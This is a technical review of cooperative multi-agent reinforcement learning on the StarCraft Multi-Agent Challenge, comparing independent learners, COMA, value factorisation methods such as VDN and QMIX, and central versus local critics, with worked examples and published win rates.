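StarCraft imposes none of these constraints, so researchers had to add them. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues limited each unit's view to a circle with a radius equal to the ranged units' weapon range. Units could no longer see most of the battlefield. They also lost attack-move, because they could attack only enemies that were already in range. A unit could not tell a dead enemy from one that was out of range, so it could waste a turn ordering an attack on either.

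Foerster and colleagues measured how much harder this made the game by testing a hand-written rule that moves the units into range and then has them all attack one enemy after another. With five Marines on each side, its win rate fell from 98 percent with the full view to 66 percent under the restrictions. It fell from 74 to 35 percent with three Marines on each side, but only from 68 to 63 percent with two Dragoons and three Zealots. The rule involves no learning, so these drops come from the restrictions. The test cannot separate the effect of the narrower view from that of losing attack-move, because both changed together.

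The units also lost some information about enemies they could still see. Foerster and colleagues list distance, relative position, type and shield as the features a unit observes, and mention hit points only for the full state used in training. Marines have no shields, so by that list a Marine could not see which enemy was wounded, much like Marine B in the earlier example.

*QMIX* (2018), which introduced the learning method of the same name, moved this kind of battle to StarCraft II, again with limited sight and no attack-move. A year later, Samvelyan and colleagues turned the set-up into a public benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In SMAC every unit can see to a distance of 9 and attack to a distance of 6, in the game's units of length. An enemy between 6 and 9 is visible but out of reach, so a unit has to learn to approach it before attacking. These distances are the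 same for every type of unit, whatever its normal sight and weapon range. Zealots fight hand to hand, so an order to attack from a distance of 5 presumably still makes them walk to the target first, which keeps a short version of attack-move.

In StarCraft II, an idle unit that comes under attack fires back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled this reflex in SMAC's friendly units by using modified copies of them, but enemy units keep it. Sending no commands worked well in Usunier and colleagues' battle of 15 Marines against 16, but it would lose in SMAC because the friendly units would stand still until they died.

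### One decision by one Marine

SMAC includes a battle of five Marines against six. Suppose that, partway through the battle, enemy 1 is at a distance of 5 from Marine 3, enemy 2 is at a distance of 8, and the other four enemies are more than 9 away. Marines 2 and 4 are beside Marine 3. Marine 1 is alive at a distance of 10 from Marine 3, and Marine 5 is dead.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Marine 3's observation has a place for every other unit on both sides, ordered by unit number. For each unit in sight, it gives the distance, horizontal and vertical offsets, health, shield and type, all scaled by their maximum values. The places for Marines 1 and 5 look the same because the observation does not distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one. If both are alive and on their way,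 Marine 3 may be right to hold the line, but if both are dead, three Marines are facing up to six enemies and should probably pull back.

SMAC can also include in a unit's observations the last action of each visible teammate, and the height and walkability of eight points around the unit. Samvelyan and colleagues left these features out of their own experiments. Marine 3 therefore could not see directly that Marine 2 had just shot enemy 1, and would have had to infer it from the enemy's falling health. They also do not list weapon cooldown among the observed features, although kiting depends on knowing when the weapon can fire again.

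A unit can remember some of what its current observation leaves out. The network that controls Marine 3 is recurrent and carries 64 numbers from one step to the next. At each step it combines them with the new observation and the Marine's last command. In principle, these numbers could record that Marine 5 was nearly dead when last seen, or that Marine 3 has just fired. Samvelyan and colleagues trained their best method with and without the recurrent part, and found that the memory was crucial when three Stalkers had to kite five Zealots but wasn't needed in an even battle between mixed groups of Stalkers and Zealots.

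The network then gives a value to each of Marine 3's 12 possible commands: move north, south, east or west, stop, do nothing, or attack one of the six enemies. SMAC also supplies a mask, which lists the currently legal commands. Doing nothing is reserved for dead units, and only enemy 1 is within the attack range of 6, so Marine 3 has six legal commands. In test battles it takes the legal command with the highest value. All the Marines choose this way at the same time, without information about each other's choices.

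Each unit has six commands plus one for each enemy (or, for a healing unit such as the Medivac, one for each teammate it can heal). The total ranges from 7, when two Stalkers attack a single stationary Spine Crawler, to 70, when two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings. In the largest case, the mask prevents a lot of pointless trial and error. It also tells a unit about its enemies. If the mask allows Marine 3 to attack enemy 1, then enemy 1 is alive and within a distance of 6. In the 2017 version, a unit could only find this out by trying the attack and seeing whether anything happened.

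Samvelyan and colleagues train a single network for all five Marines to speed up learning. Each Marine runs its own copy, with its own memory, and the input includes a label from 1 to 5. Without the label, two Marines with the same history would always assign the same values to their commands. The label lets the team settle on conventions like those Boutilier described, for example that Marine 2 goes left when both sides are equally good.

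During training, a second description of the battle is available, which Samvelyan and colleagues call the global state. The units are not allowed to use it when they fight.

| | One unit's observation | Global state, in training only |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Units within 9, relative to the observer | All units, relative to the centre of the map |
| Health, shield and type | Units within 9 | All units |
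| Weapon cooldown | Not listed | Friendly units |
| Last commands | Visible teammates (optional) | All friendly units |

The description of the global state lists cooldowns only for friendly units. An MDP's state must also include the enemy's cooldowns, so the global state is not quite complete, and even a central controller that read it would lack them.

### Rewards, enemies and battles

By default, SMAC rewards the team at each step for the damage it deals, with 10 extra points for each kill and 200 for winning. Unlike the 2017 reward, which subtracted half the damage the team took, this reward has no direct penalty for taking damage. Samvelyan and colleagues call it the shaped reward because it guides the team towards a win before the team has achieved one.

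Shaping can also reward the wrong outcome. A StarCraft II Marine has 45 hit points, so killing all six enemies and winning is worth $6 \times 45 + 6 \times 10 + 200 = 530$ points, which SMAC scales to a maximum of about 20. A team that kills five Marines and then loses still gets at least 275 points, a little over half the maximum. The alternative is a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This depends only on the result of the battle, but the team learns almost nothing from it early in training, when it loses every battle. With either reward, the team loses if it runs out of time, so it can't avoid defeat just by running away.

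The game's built-in AI, set to "very difficult", controls all the enemy units centrally and sends them to attack at the start. This script never learns, although its behaviour varies from one battle to the next. A team that trains against the script for millions of steps can learn habits that work only against it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HLSMAC*, describe a later variant, SMAC-Hard, whose designers vary the opponent's strategy for this reason.

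SMAC has 14 battles, with between 2 and 27 learning units. In some, the two armies are the same, and in others the learners are outnumbered, as with 27 Marines against 30. A few require a particular trick. In one, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them.

To check that the battles were hard enough, Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple rule that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy until it dies, and they let the rule ignore the sight limit. It won 90 percent of battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, 12 percent with 10 Marines against 11, and none in nine of the 14 scenarios. Simple focus fire is not enough for most of SMAC, but the rule could be failing because of overkill, poor positioning or both, so the result is weak evidence about whether the battles need separate units to cooperate on partial information.

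### Rules that StarCraft does not have

An obvious objection is that SMAC's need for decentralised control is artificial. The game reports the health and position of the units to a single program, and SMAC then hides most of this from each unit. It also replaces the units' own sight and weapon ranges with fixed values and stops them from defending themselves without orders. The opponent has a central commander and none of these restrictions. Anyone who only wants to win StarCraft battles has no reason to accept them and would do better to start with a central controller.

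Samvelyan and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their units are "excessively restricted compared to normal full gameplay" and that SMAC is not meant for training agents to play the full game. They wanted a standard test of cooperation between agents that each see only part of the situation. At the time, most researchers in the field tested their methods on small problems they had invented themselves, which made it hard to measure progress. StarCraft II was a detailed simulation that many people already knew, and researchers could control each unit separately.

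On that view, it doesn't matter that the restrictions are artificial, and some restriction is necessary. If every unit could see the whole battle, each could carry out its part of a central plan, a step Amato calls trivial, and the units would be decentralised in name only. Foerster and colleagues gave a similar reason for using a narrow field of view, saying they wanted a benchmark that was "meaningfully decentralised".

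This seems a good answer to the objection as stated, but SMAC still has to be judged by how well it represents the problems that motivated it. Rashid and colleagues compare its units' limited sight with that of self-driving cars and drones. SMAC is harsher than those settings in that its units can't send each other messages, whereas the drones of Li and colleagues share their positions. It is easier in other ways, because each unit receives a list of its legal commands and exact distances and health values for everything within a range of 9. Li and colleagues complain that most learning methods for teams assume clean inputs of this kind and so avoid the difficulty of noisy sensors. Good results in SMAC therefore show that a method can coordinate separate units without messages, but not that it can cope with unreliable perception.

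It is also possible that the restrictions hide little that the units need. Tessera and colleagues found that memory mattered in fewer than half of their scenarios, which supports this, as does the decision to revise SMAC in 2022.

### What a win rate measures

In SMAC, the win rate is the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out. In these battles, each unit acts only on its own history, without random exploration. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps to run 32 test battles, and recommend reporting the median win rate across five separate training runs.

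These figures are less precise than they look. With 32 battles, a team whose true win rate is 50 percent will often score anywhere from 41 to 59 percent. The median of five runs is steadier, but the final results that Samvelyan and colleagues report are the highest median from about 25 tests over the last 250,000 training steps. Picking the best of these noisy results tends to overstate every method's performance, probably most for unstable methods. WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, also warns in the software's public repository, *SMAC*, that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II, and that users must not compare new results with the group's original ones.

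If two learning methods run on the same version with the same settings, a large difference in win rate is good evidence that one of them trains better teams for that battle. A comparison with a central controller is much less informative. If a controller that sees the whole map and has attack-move wins more often than a SMAC team, any of the restrictions on the SMAC team could be the cause. The win rate also doesn't measure how the team would do against another opponent, or with a sixth Marine, since the network's input and output have a fixed place for each unit.

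A win rate of zero can be misleading too. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a SMAC team with a 0 percent win rate that fought well enough to gain a clear advantage in numbers, then fought poorly and lost to a single remaining enemy. A multimodal language model used recordings of the team to choose what it should practise next. The model kept the team on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent.

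A perfect score on SMAC covers only a small part of what StarCraft armies do. Hong and colleagues point out that its standard maps measure 32 by 32, that units can do little more than move, stop and attack, and that killing every enemy is the only way to win. They built 12 larger battles that reward other strategies. In one, the team's seven Zealots are too far from its base to save it from 14 attacking enemy units. The Zealots can win by marching on the enemy's base, which makes the attackers turn back and arrive in scattered groups that the Zealots can defeat one at a time.

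## Training with the full state, acting without it

SMAC's units are not allowed to use the global state when they fight, but the program that trains them is. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses the global state to train policies that then act without it, so the finished team looks just like the teams in the previous section. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang et al., 2026) describes CTDE as the dominant paradigm in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

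A team trained with the full state still consists of separate policies that each see only part of it, so the best it can reach is $V_{\text{separate}}$ from the earlier ordering. The full state can only help a learner get closer to that limit. Researchers disagree about how best to use it and whether it helps much.

Most CTDE methods train the units' separate policies directly and use the full state only in extra networks that are discarded after training. An alternative is to train a central controller first and then teach the units to copy its orders. Rashid and colleagues point out that this can go wrong because the orders depend on information the units will not have. For example, units that copy a controller with full sight never learn to scout.

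### Learning alone among other learners

The alternative to CTDE is independent learning, in which each unit runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each unit learns with the deep Q-network method from only its own history, so training does not need the global state.

Learning is difficult because the teammates are learning too. In the earlier example, two Marines earn 3 if both shoot, or 2 if the first one pulls back, whatever the second does. If the second Marine shoots with probability $p$, shooting is worth $3p$ to the first Marine, which beats pulling back only if $p$ is above two thirds. Early in training $p$ is about ½, so the first Marine learns to pull back. The second Marine's choice then makes no difference to the reward, so that Marine has nothing to learn from and $p$ stays near ½. Both Marines'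 estimates are correct given what the other does, but the team keeps earning 2 when it could earn 3.

Now suppose the second Marine starts shooting 90 percent of the time, perhaps because of what it has learned in other situations. Shooting becomes worth 2.7 to the first Marine, so its old estimates are wrong even though the game has not changed. The transition probabilities the first Marine faces have shifted because they include its teammate's behaviour. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The guarantee that Q-learning eventually finds the right values assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it does not apply to IQL, even with unlimited exploration.

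IQL also trains on a replay memory, a store of past steps that it samples repeatedly. This makes the problem worse, because a stored step in which the first Marine shot alone and gained nothing reflects how its teammate used to behave. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, argue that this limits IQL where units must coordinate closely. Independent learners that train only on fresh battles are less affected, because their data match their teammates' current behaviour.

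Independent learning is still a respectable baseline. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine methods on 25 cooperative tasks, including five SMAC battles, with five training runs each. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, IQL had the highest average return, although three other methods were not significantly different from it. Stalkers win that battle by kiting, which each can do alone.

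### One critic and a separate comparison for each unit

Independent learners also have trouble assigning credit. Every unit receives the same reward, so a Marine gets 10 points for a kill it had nothing to do with. Foerster and colleagues designed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, to address this problem.

COMA is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic is a network that estimates future reward, and training uses these estimates to determine which of the actor's choices to make more likely. Only the actor runs in battle, so the critic can use any information available in training. COMA's critic estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, the team's future reward when it takes joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in global state $s$.

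The simplest way to use a central critic is to ask whether things went better than expected and give every unit the answer. This does not separate the units' contributions. COMA instead gives unit $a$ its own signal, called the counterfactual advantage:

$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - b, \qquad b = \sum_{c} \pi^a(c \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the teammates' actions, which stay fixed, and $c$ runs over all the commands that unit $a$ could have chosen. The sum $b$ is the average value of these commands, weighted by the probability the unit's policy gave each one. The advantage is therefore the value of the command the unit chose minus this average.

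Suppose three Marines face two enemies, and enemy 1 has 10 hit points left, so two shots will kill it. Marine 3 shoots enemy 1 with probability 0.5, shoots enemy 2 with probability 0.3 and steps back with probability 0.2. The table gives made-up critic values for each of these commands in two cases.

| Marine 3's command | Probability | Value when Marines 1 and 2 both shoot enemy 1 | Value when Marine 1 shoots enemy 1 and Marine 2 shoots enemy 2 |
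|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot enemy 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Shoot enemy 2 | 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Step back | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 7.6 | 6.8 |

Marine 3 shoots enemy 1 in both cases. In the first case its teammates were already killing that enemy, so the shot is overkill and the advantage is $7 - 7.6 = -0.6$. In the second case its shot completes the kill, and the advantage is $9 - 6.8 = +2.2$. With a shared signal, if the critic had expected a value of 6 from this state, every Marine in the first case would receive $7 - 6 = +1$, including the one that wasted its shot.

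An older idea, difference rewards, makes a similar comparison by running the step again with one unit's command replaced by a default. This needs an extra simulation for each unit, and someone has to choose the default. A program also can't reset StarCraft to an arbitrary moment and replay it exactly. COMA instead uses its critic to estimate the alternatives. The critic network takes the teammates' commands as input and outputs one value for each of the unit's commands. With five units and 12 commands each, it has 12 outputs rather than one for each of the 248,832 joint actions.

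Subtracting the average changes every signal, so it could conceivably change what the policies learn. It doesn't, on average. A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$, multiplied by the signal. Researchers call the subtracted average $b$ the baseline. Since it depends on the state and the teammates' commands but not on $u^a$, the command that unit $a$ chose, its expected contribution is

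$$\sum_{u^a} \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)\, \nabla \log \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)\; b \;=\; b \sum_{u^a} \nabla \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a) \;=\; b\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The teammates' commands can stay fixed throughout because each unit draws its command separately.

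The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. For example, a Marine might either shoot, worth 9, or hold, worth 4, each with probability ½, with one adjustable number setting the odds. The direction $\nabla \log \pi$ is then $+½$ when it shoots and $-½$ when it holds. Without a baseline, the two possible updates are $+4.5$ and $-2$, which average 1.25. With a baseline of 6.5, they are $2.5 \times ½$ and $-2.5 \times (-½)$. Both equal 1.25, so a single sample is enough to find the average.

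Foerster and colleagues prove that, given an idealised critic and slow enough updates, COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. The team that settled for 2 instead of 3 could therefore remain stuck. In their StarCraft battles, COMA beat independent actor-critic learners every time, but it has done less well since. Papoudakis and colleagues found it among the weakest of their nine methods and blamed very high variance in the advantages. A likely reason is that the advantage is a small difference between large numbers, such as 7 and 7.6, so modest errors in the critic can outweigh it. Rashid and colleagues also found COMA well behind IQL and the factorised methods on SMAC, and attributed this to its inability to reuse old battles.

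### From a sum to a mixing network

Value factorisation uses the global state without a separate actor. The learner estimates a team value $Q_{tot}$ for each joint action by combining one value $Q_a$ per unit, which depends only on that unit's history and command. After training, each unit takes the command with its highest $Q_a$, without computing $Q_{tot}$.

For this to work, the units' separate choices must add up to the best joint action under $Q_{tot}$. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make the team value a sum, as value decomposition networks (VDN) do:

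$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a} Q_a(\tau^a, u^a).$$

Raising any term raises the total, so the total is highest when each unit maximises its own term. During training, the learner compares the sum with the team reward and uses the error to update every unit's network. The networks learn the division of the reward among units that best fits the data, so no one has to specify it. However, VDN ignores the global state, and a sum can represent only some kinds of teamwork.

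Rashid and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a two-step game. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the pair will play. The first game gives a reward of 7 whatever they do. The second gives 8 if both choose command B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of one value per agent can match these rewards, because choosing B adds 1 if the partner doesn't choose it and 7 if the partner does. When all four combinations are equally common, the closest sum gives 6.5 for both choosing B, and the trained VDN learned 6.51. VDN would play the second game correctly, but it chooses the first because 6.51 is less than 7. QMIX learned the true value of 8 and chose the second game.

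QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the units' values as input and outputs $Q_{tot}$. Its weights can't be negative, so raising one unit's value can never lower the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every unit } a.$$

Under this condition, the units maximise $Q_{tot}$ when each chooses the command it values most. Replacing the first unit's command in any joint action with the one that unit values most raises that unit's value or leaves it the same. The other inputs don't change, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. The same holds as each of the other units' commands is replaced in turn. Once every unit has its preferred command, the team value is at least as high as that of the original joint action, whichever one that was.

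The same property reduces the computation needed for training. To learn from a step, QMIX needs the value of the best joint action at the next step. With five units and 12 commands each, it finds this by comparing 60 values instead of 248,832.

QMIX uses separate networks, called hypernetworks, to compute the mixing weights from the global state, and takes absolute values to keep the weights non-negative. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be too restrictive, because $Q_{tot}$ could then never fall as a quantity such as enemy health rose. With hypernetworks, the state can affect $Q_{tot}$ in any way, and the only constraint is that $Q_{tot}$ must never fall when a unit's own value rises. Because the weights depend on the state, a wounded Marine's choices can matter much more in some states than in others.

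Partial sight is a further limit because a unit's values depend on its history. A Marine that can't see which enemy is wounded may rank its commands wrongly, and no mixing weights can correct the ranking.

### A game that QMIX gets wrong

Each unit ranks its commands in a single order that can't depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. Such a ranking fails when overkill is possible, because the value of a shot depends on who else is shooting. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tests this limit with a game for two agents, each with three commands. This report gives the commands StarCraft names.

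| | Charge | Hold | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Hold** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Retreat** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team scores best when both agents charge and very badly when only one does. Son and colleagues trained each method on 20,000 steps of purely random play, so every combination of actions came up many times and a failure couldn't be due to lack of exploration. QMIX learned a value of about −8 for every combination in which at least one agent charges and about 0 for the rest. Both agents therefore hold or retreat, and the team scores 0. VDN also avoided charging.

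The −8 is the average of the one 8 and the four −12s. Once an agent ranks charging below holding, the mixing network can't give a joint charge a higher value than a lone one, so its closest fit to the true values gives all five outcomes the same number.

QMIX could have learned a better table, with 8 for the joint charge and −6 everywhere else, that also satisfies the non-negative condition. This table's total squared error is 288, compared with 320 for the one QMIX learned, and it leads both agents to charge. Training probably missed it because charging looks bad at the start, when an agent's partner acts at random. Charging then gets $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 \approx -5.3$ on average, while holding gets −4. If the penalty for charging alone were 14 or more instead of 12, even the table with the smallest error would rank charging last.

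*Weighted QMIX* (2020) attributes such failures to QMIX weighting every joint action equally, and gives more weight to the better ones. If the 8 counted ten times as much as any other entry, the average for charging in the example would rise to about +4.7, while holding would stay at −4. The paper proves that two weightings always recover the best joint action. The method also has to learn a second, unrestricted team value to determine which joint actions should get the extra weight.

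Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, likewise learns an unrestricted team value alongside the units' separate ones. The units' values must sum to the team value for the joint action the units prefer, and to at least the team value for every other joint action. In the matrix game, the two agents' values for charging were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to 8. Their sums for one-sided charges were between about 1.9 and 6.1, far above −12, but this does no harm because they stay below 8.

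QTRAN's advantage has not carried over to StarCraft. Rashid and colleagues tested it on three SMAC battles. It performed poorly with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, and it learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX in an easier battle. Enforcing QTRAN's rule exactly would require checking every joint action, so the method only penalises violations, and Rashid and colleagues report that this penalty is hard to optimise. Amato notes that newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

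A richer team value is not enough if the learner rarely reaches the good outcome. Papoudakis and colleagues include a similar game, repeated for 25 rounds, in which two agents earn 10 per round for the right combination and 2 for a safe one, and are penalised for certain mismatches. With no penalty, all nine methods reached or nearly reached the maximum of 250. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine learned the safe choice and scored about 50, including those with central critics and no restriction on how the units' values combine.

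### How much the limit matters on SMAC

Defenders of QMIX can reply that StarCraft battles rarely resemble the matrix game, because missing a joint charge by a fraction of a second is seldom fatal and the units get another decision almost at once. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tuned QMIX with a search as large as the one they gave their own methods, and trained it for up to 10 million steps on 23 SMAC battles. Its median win rate was above 90 percent in 15 of them and above 80 percent in 20. The other three were five Marines against six (76 percent), 27 Marines against 30 (39 percent) and six Hydralisks against eight Zealots (9 percent). Other methods did much better in the last two, so separate policies could win those battles, but the results don't show whether QMIX's restriction or something else in its training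 caused its low win rates.

QMIX's extra flexibility over VDN may not matter much on SMAC either. Rashid and colleagues found QMIX ahead of VDN across the 14 battles, but Papoudakis and colleagues found the two mostly level in the five they tried. In the hardest mixed battle, with ten units against twelve, the average returns were 18.4 and 18.5.

### A central critic against a local one

Yu and colleagues tested two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO estimates the advantage using a critic that predicts the state's value. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic sees only what the unit sees, while in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) it also receives the global state. The actors are the same, so comparing the two versions is close to a direct test of what the full state adds during training.

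The table gives each method's median win rate, in percent, on six of the harder battles. Each median is taken over six training runs from different random starts, with the standard deviation across those runs in brackets.

| Battle | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v. 6 Marines | 87.5 (2.3) | 89.1 (2.5) | 75.8 (3.7) |
| 27 Marines v. 30 Marines | 69.5 (11.8) | 93.8 (2.4) | 39.1 (9.8) |
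| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 84.4 (33.3) | 88.3 (3.7) | 9.4 (2.0) |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 82.8 (19.1) | 84.4 (34.0) | 82.8 (5.3) |
| 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 98.4 (3.1) | 100.0 (1.2) | 84.4 (2.5) |
| Mixed force of 10 v. 12 | 86.7 (7.3) | 90.6 (2.8) | 87.5 (2.6) |

The central critic has a clear advantage in only one battle, 27 Marines against 30, where MAPPO won 94 percent of games and IPPO won 70 percent. In the other 22 battles the gap was less than four points, which is small compared with the differences between runs of the same method. IPPO never had the higher win rate, so the central critic may have a small general benefit, but six runs are too few to establish it.

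*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) had already reported that IPPO beat QMIX and an earlier MAPPO on several SMAC battles, some of them hard. It concludes that SMAC doesn't contain the obstacles that defeat independent learners in certain matrix games, and that the value of the central state there is unclear. PPO's small updates probably help too, because if each Marine's policy changes only a little at a time, its teammates' environment changes slowly. Yu and colleagues suggest this is why large updates and heavy reuse of the same data both hurt performance in their experiments.

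Papoudakis and colleagues got different results. They trained these methods for 40 million steps and measured the reward collected, on a scale that normally tops out at about 20. With three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, MAPPO scored 20.4 and IPPO 13.4. In the mixed battle of ten against twelve, MAPPO scored 17.8 and IPPO 11.4. The differences between the two methods in the other three battles were within the noise. When a simpler algorithm replaced PPO, the local critic scored 18.6 and the central critic 9.0 with six Zealots against 24 Zerglings. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, IPPO won 97 percent of the Stalker and Zealot battles. Tuning and implementation evidently matter at least as much as the critic's inputs, so a gap in a single paper is weak evidence about central critics in general.

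Yu and colleagues also found that the form of the global information affects performance. A critic that received all the units' observations joined end to end did poorly, especially with many units, because the input was so long. SMAC's global state worked better but fell behind in the harder battles. It omits the identity and legal commands of the unit being evaluated. The best critics combined the global state with the unit's own observation, and MAPPO's figures in the table come from a version that also removes the overlap between them. The central critic helped more in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards but their own. MAPPO and IPPO scored about the same with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

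### What a critic should be given

There are two theoretical reasons to doubt that more information always improves a critic. An analysis published by Lyu and colleagues in 2023, and summarised by McAlinden and colleagues, compares critics that use a unit's own history, all units' histories, or the global state.

If their values are exact, a critic that uses every unit's history updates the policies in the same direction on average as one that uses only the unit's own history, but with more noise. In the earlier example with two Marines, A always shoots the wounded enemy, and B can't see whether that enemy is on the left or the right. When B shoots left, a critic with everyone's information gives the shot a value of 1 if the wounded enemy is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. A critic limited to B's history always gives ½. Both critics' values average ½, and B can't act on the difference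 between 1 and 0, so the extra information only adds noise to B's updates.

A critic given only the global state can be wrong even on average. Suppose Marine B can spend two decisions either stepping up a ridge and back, which shows it the wounded enemy, or stepping the other way and back, which shows it nothing. The global state is then the same in both cases, because only B's memory differs. If B shoots the right enemy every time after looking and half the time otherwise, the true values are 1 and ½. But the critic can give the state only one value, which is ¾ if B has looked in half of its battles.

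Most critics bootstrap, meaning they learn the value of one step from their own estimate for the next. The value of ¾ then spreads back to the ridge and to the other side, and B gets no credit for looking. Lyu and colleagues show that such errors have no upper bound. These errors don't arise when the critic is only a baseline and the rest of the signal comes from rewards the team actually received, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the unit's command doesn't change the expected gradient.

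According to the same analysis, a critic that receives both the histories and the global state avoids this bias, though it is noisier than one that uses histories alone. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a critic for teams that search for targets by sight and sound, and includes a proof that adding the state to the joint history introduces no bias. MAPPO comes close to this design, because its critic has its own memory and takes the unit's observation as input. The bias may partly explain why Yu and colleagues' critics did worse with the supplied global state alone, although they attribute the difference to missing local details.

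These results assume that the critic's values are exact. In practice, the argument for a central critic is that it is easier to make accurate. *TABX* (2026) tests this in a fast battle simulator whose designers can vary how much of the value depends on information that single units lack. Where the value depended heavily on such information, the central critic's estimates had a much lower error. Where local observations were enough, the central critic had little or no advantage, and some of these battles serve to reveal central critics that rely on irrelevant details. This fits the SMAC results if local observations are enough in most SMAC battles, as Tessera and colleagues' finding about memory suggests.

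McAlinden and colleagues also show that more information can reduce noise. In their example, six agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if all six match. Two of them are learning and choose 0 together 80 percent of the time. The other four have a fixed habit, drawn at random for each game, of mostly choosing 0 or mostly choosing 1. A critic that sees only the learners' histories predicts 0.30 points per round. One that also sees the other four agents' histories predicts 0.52 or 0.07, depending on their habit. Subtracting the better-informed baseline reduces the variance of the estimated advantage of choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. If the learners choose 0 only 20 percent of the time, the better-informed baseline increases the variance instead. The gain depends on whether situations that are good for the policy in general are also good for the particular command.

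They then trained Marines for the SMAC battle of eight against nine, with other policies controlling some of the eight. The critic that also saw those teammates' histories did at least as well as the one that didn't. With one of their two training methods, it raised the average return by 0.5 to 1.0 when the Marines fought alongside policies trained by five other methods, and all five differences were statistically significant. With the other method, a transformer that issues commands in sequence, the differences were not significant.

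New CTDE methods still use central critics. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains SMAC units partly on imagined battles generated by a learned model of the game. During training, a joint predictor uses every unit's state and command to estimate what each unit will observe next, and a central critic scores the result. Each policy still learns only from a state that its unit could have built from its own observations, so the method avoids training units on information they will lack in battle. It beat the strongest rival without a learned model on seven of eight SMAC battles. This result supports the method as a whole, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the predictor and the critic, which both use central information.

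## Does deciding for all units together win more battles?

In principle, the best central controller does at least as well as the best team of separate policies. It is harder to tell whether learned central controllers win more battles in practice, because most comparisons change several things at once.

### COMA beside the published central controllers

Foerster and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison when they introduced COMA in 2017. They trained it 35 times on each of four small battles with equal sides, using the narrow view and no attack-move, and compared its win rates with those Usunier and colleagues had published for their central controllers. The table also shows the hand-written focus-fire rule that Foerster and colleagues used to measure how much those restrictions reduced performance. All figures are percentages of battles won against the built-in AI.

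| Units on each side | COMA, average run | COMA, best run | Central DQN | Central zero-order | Rule, full view | Rule, local view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 87 | 98 | – | – | 74 | 35 |
| 5 Marines | 81 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 66 |
| 5 Wraiths | 82 | 98 | 70 | 74 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 47 | 65 | 61 | 90 | 68 | 63 |

Foerster and colleagues conclude that in most settings their best runs perform about as well as the best published central controllers. They compare best runs because they treat the central controllers' figures as best runs too. The conclusion is fair for the best runs, but COMA's average is 19 points behind the zero-order controller with five Marines and 43 points behind with Dragoons and Zealots. The 95 percent confidence interval on the Dragoon and Zealot average is 5 points either way. If that reflects the spread between runs, the standard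 deviation is about 15 points, so luck alone can put the best of 35 runs well above a typical one.

The central controllers also had the full view and attack-move, and the hand-written rule gives some idea of how much these help. With five Marines, the rule loses 32 points when the restrictions apply, while COMA's average is only 19 points behind the central controller. The restrictions alone could therefore explain the whole gap. COMA may even have made up some of the loss, since it beat the restricted rule by 15 points.

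The same reasoning doesn't work for the Dragoons and Zealots, where the restrictions lower the rule's win rate by only 5 points but COMA's best run is 25 points behind the zero-order controller. The restrictions could lower a learned controller's win rate by more than 5 points, since it may rely on the full view more than a simple rule does. The learning method can also make a difference this large, which weakens what otherwise looks like the table's best evidence for central control. The central DQN finished 29 points behind the zero-order controller, although the two differed only in how they learned. COMA also averaged 47 percent, below the 63 percent that the rule won under the same restrictions, so better separate policies evidently existed and COMA usually failed to find them.

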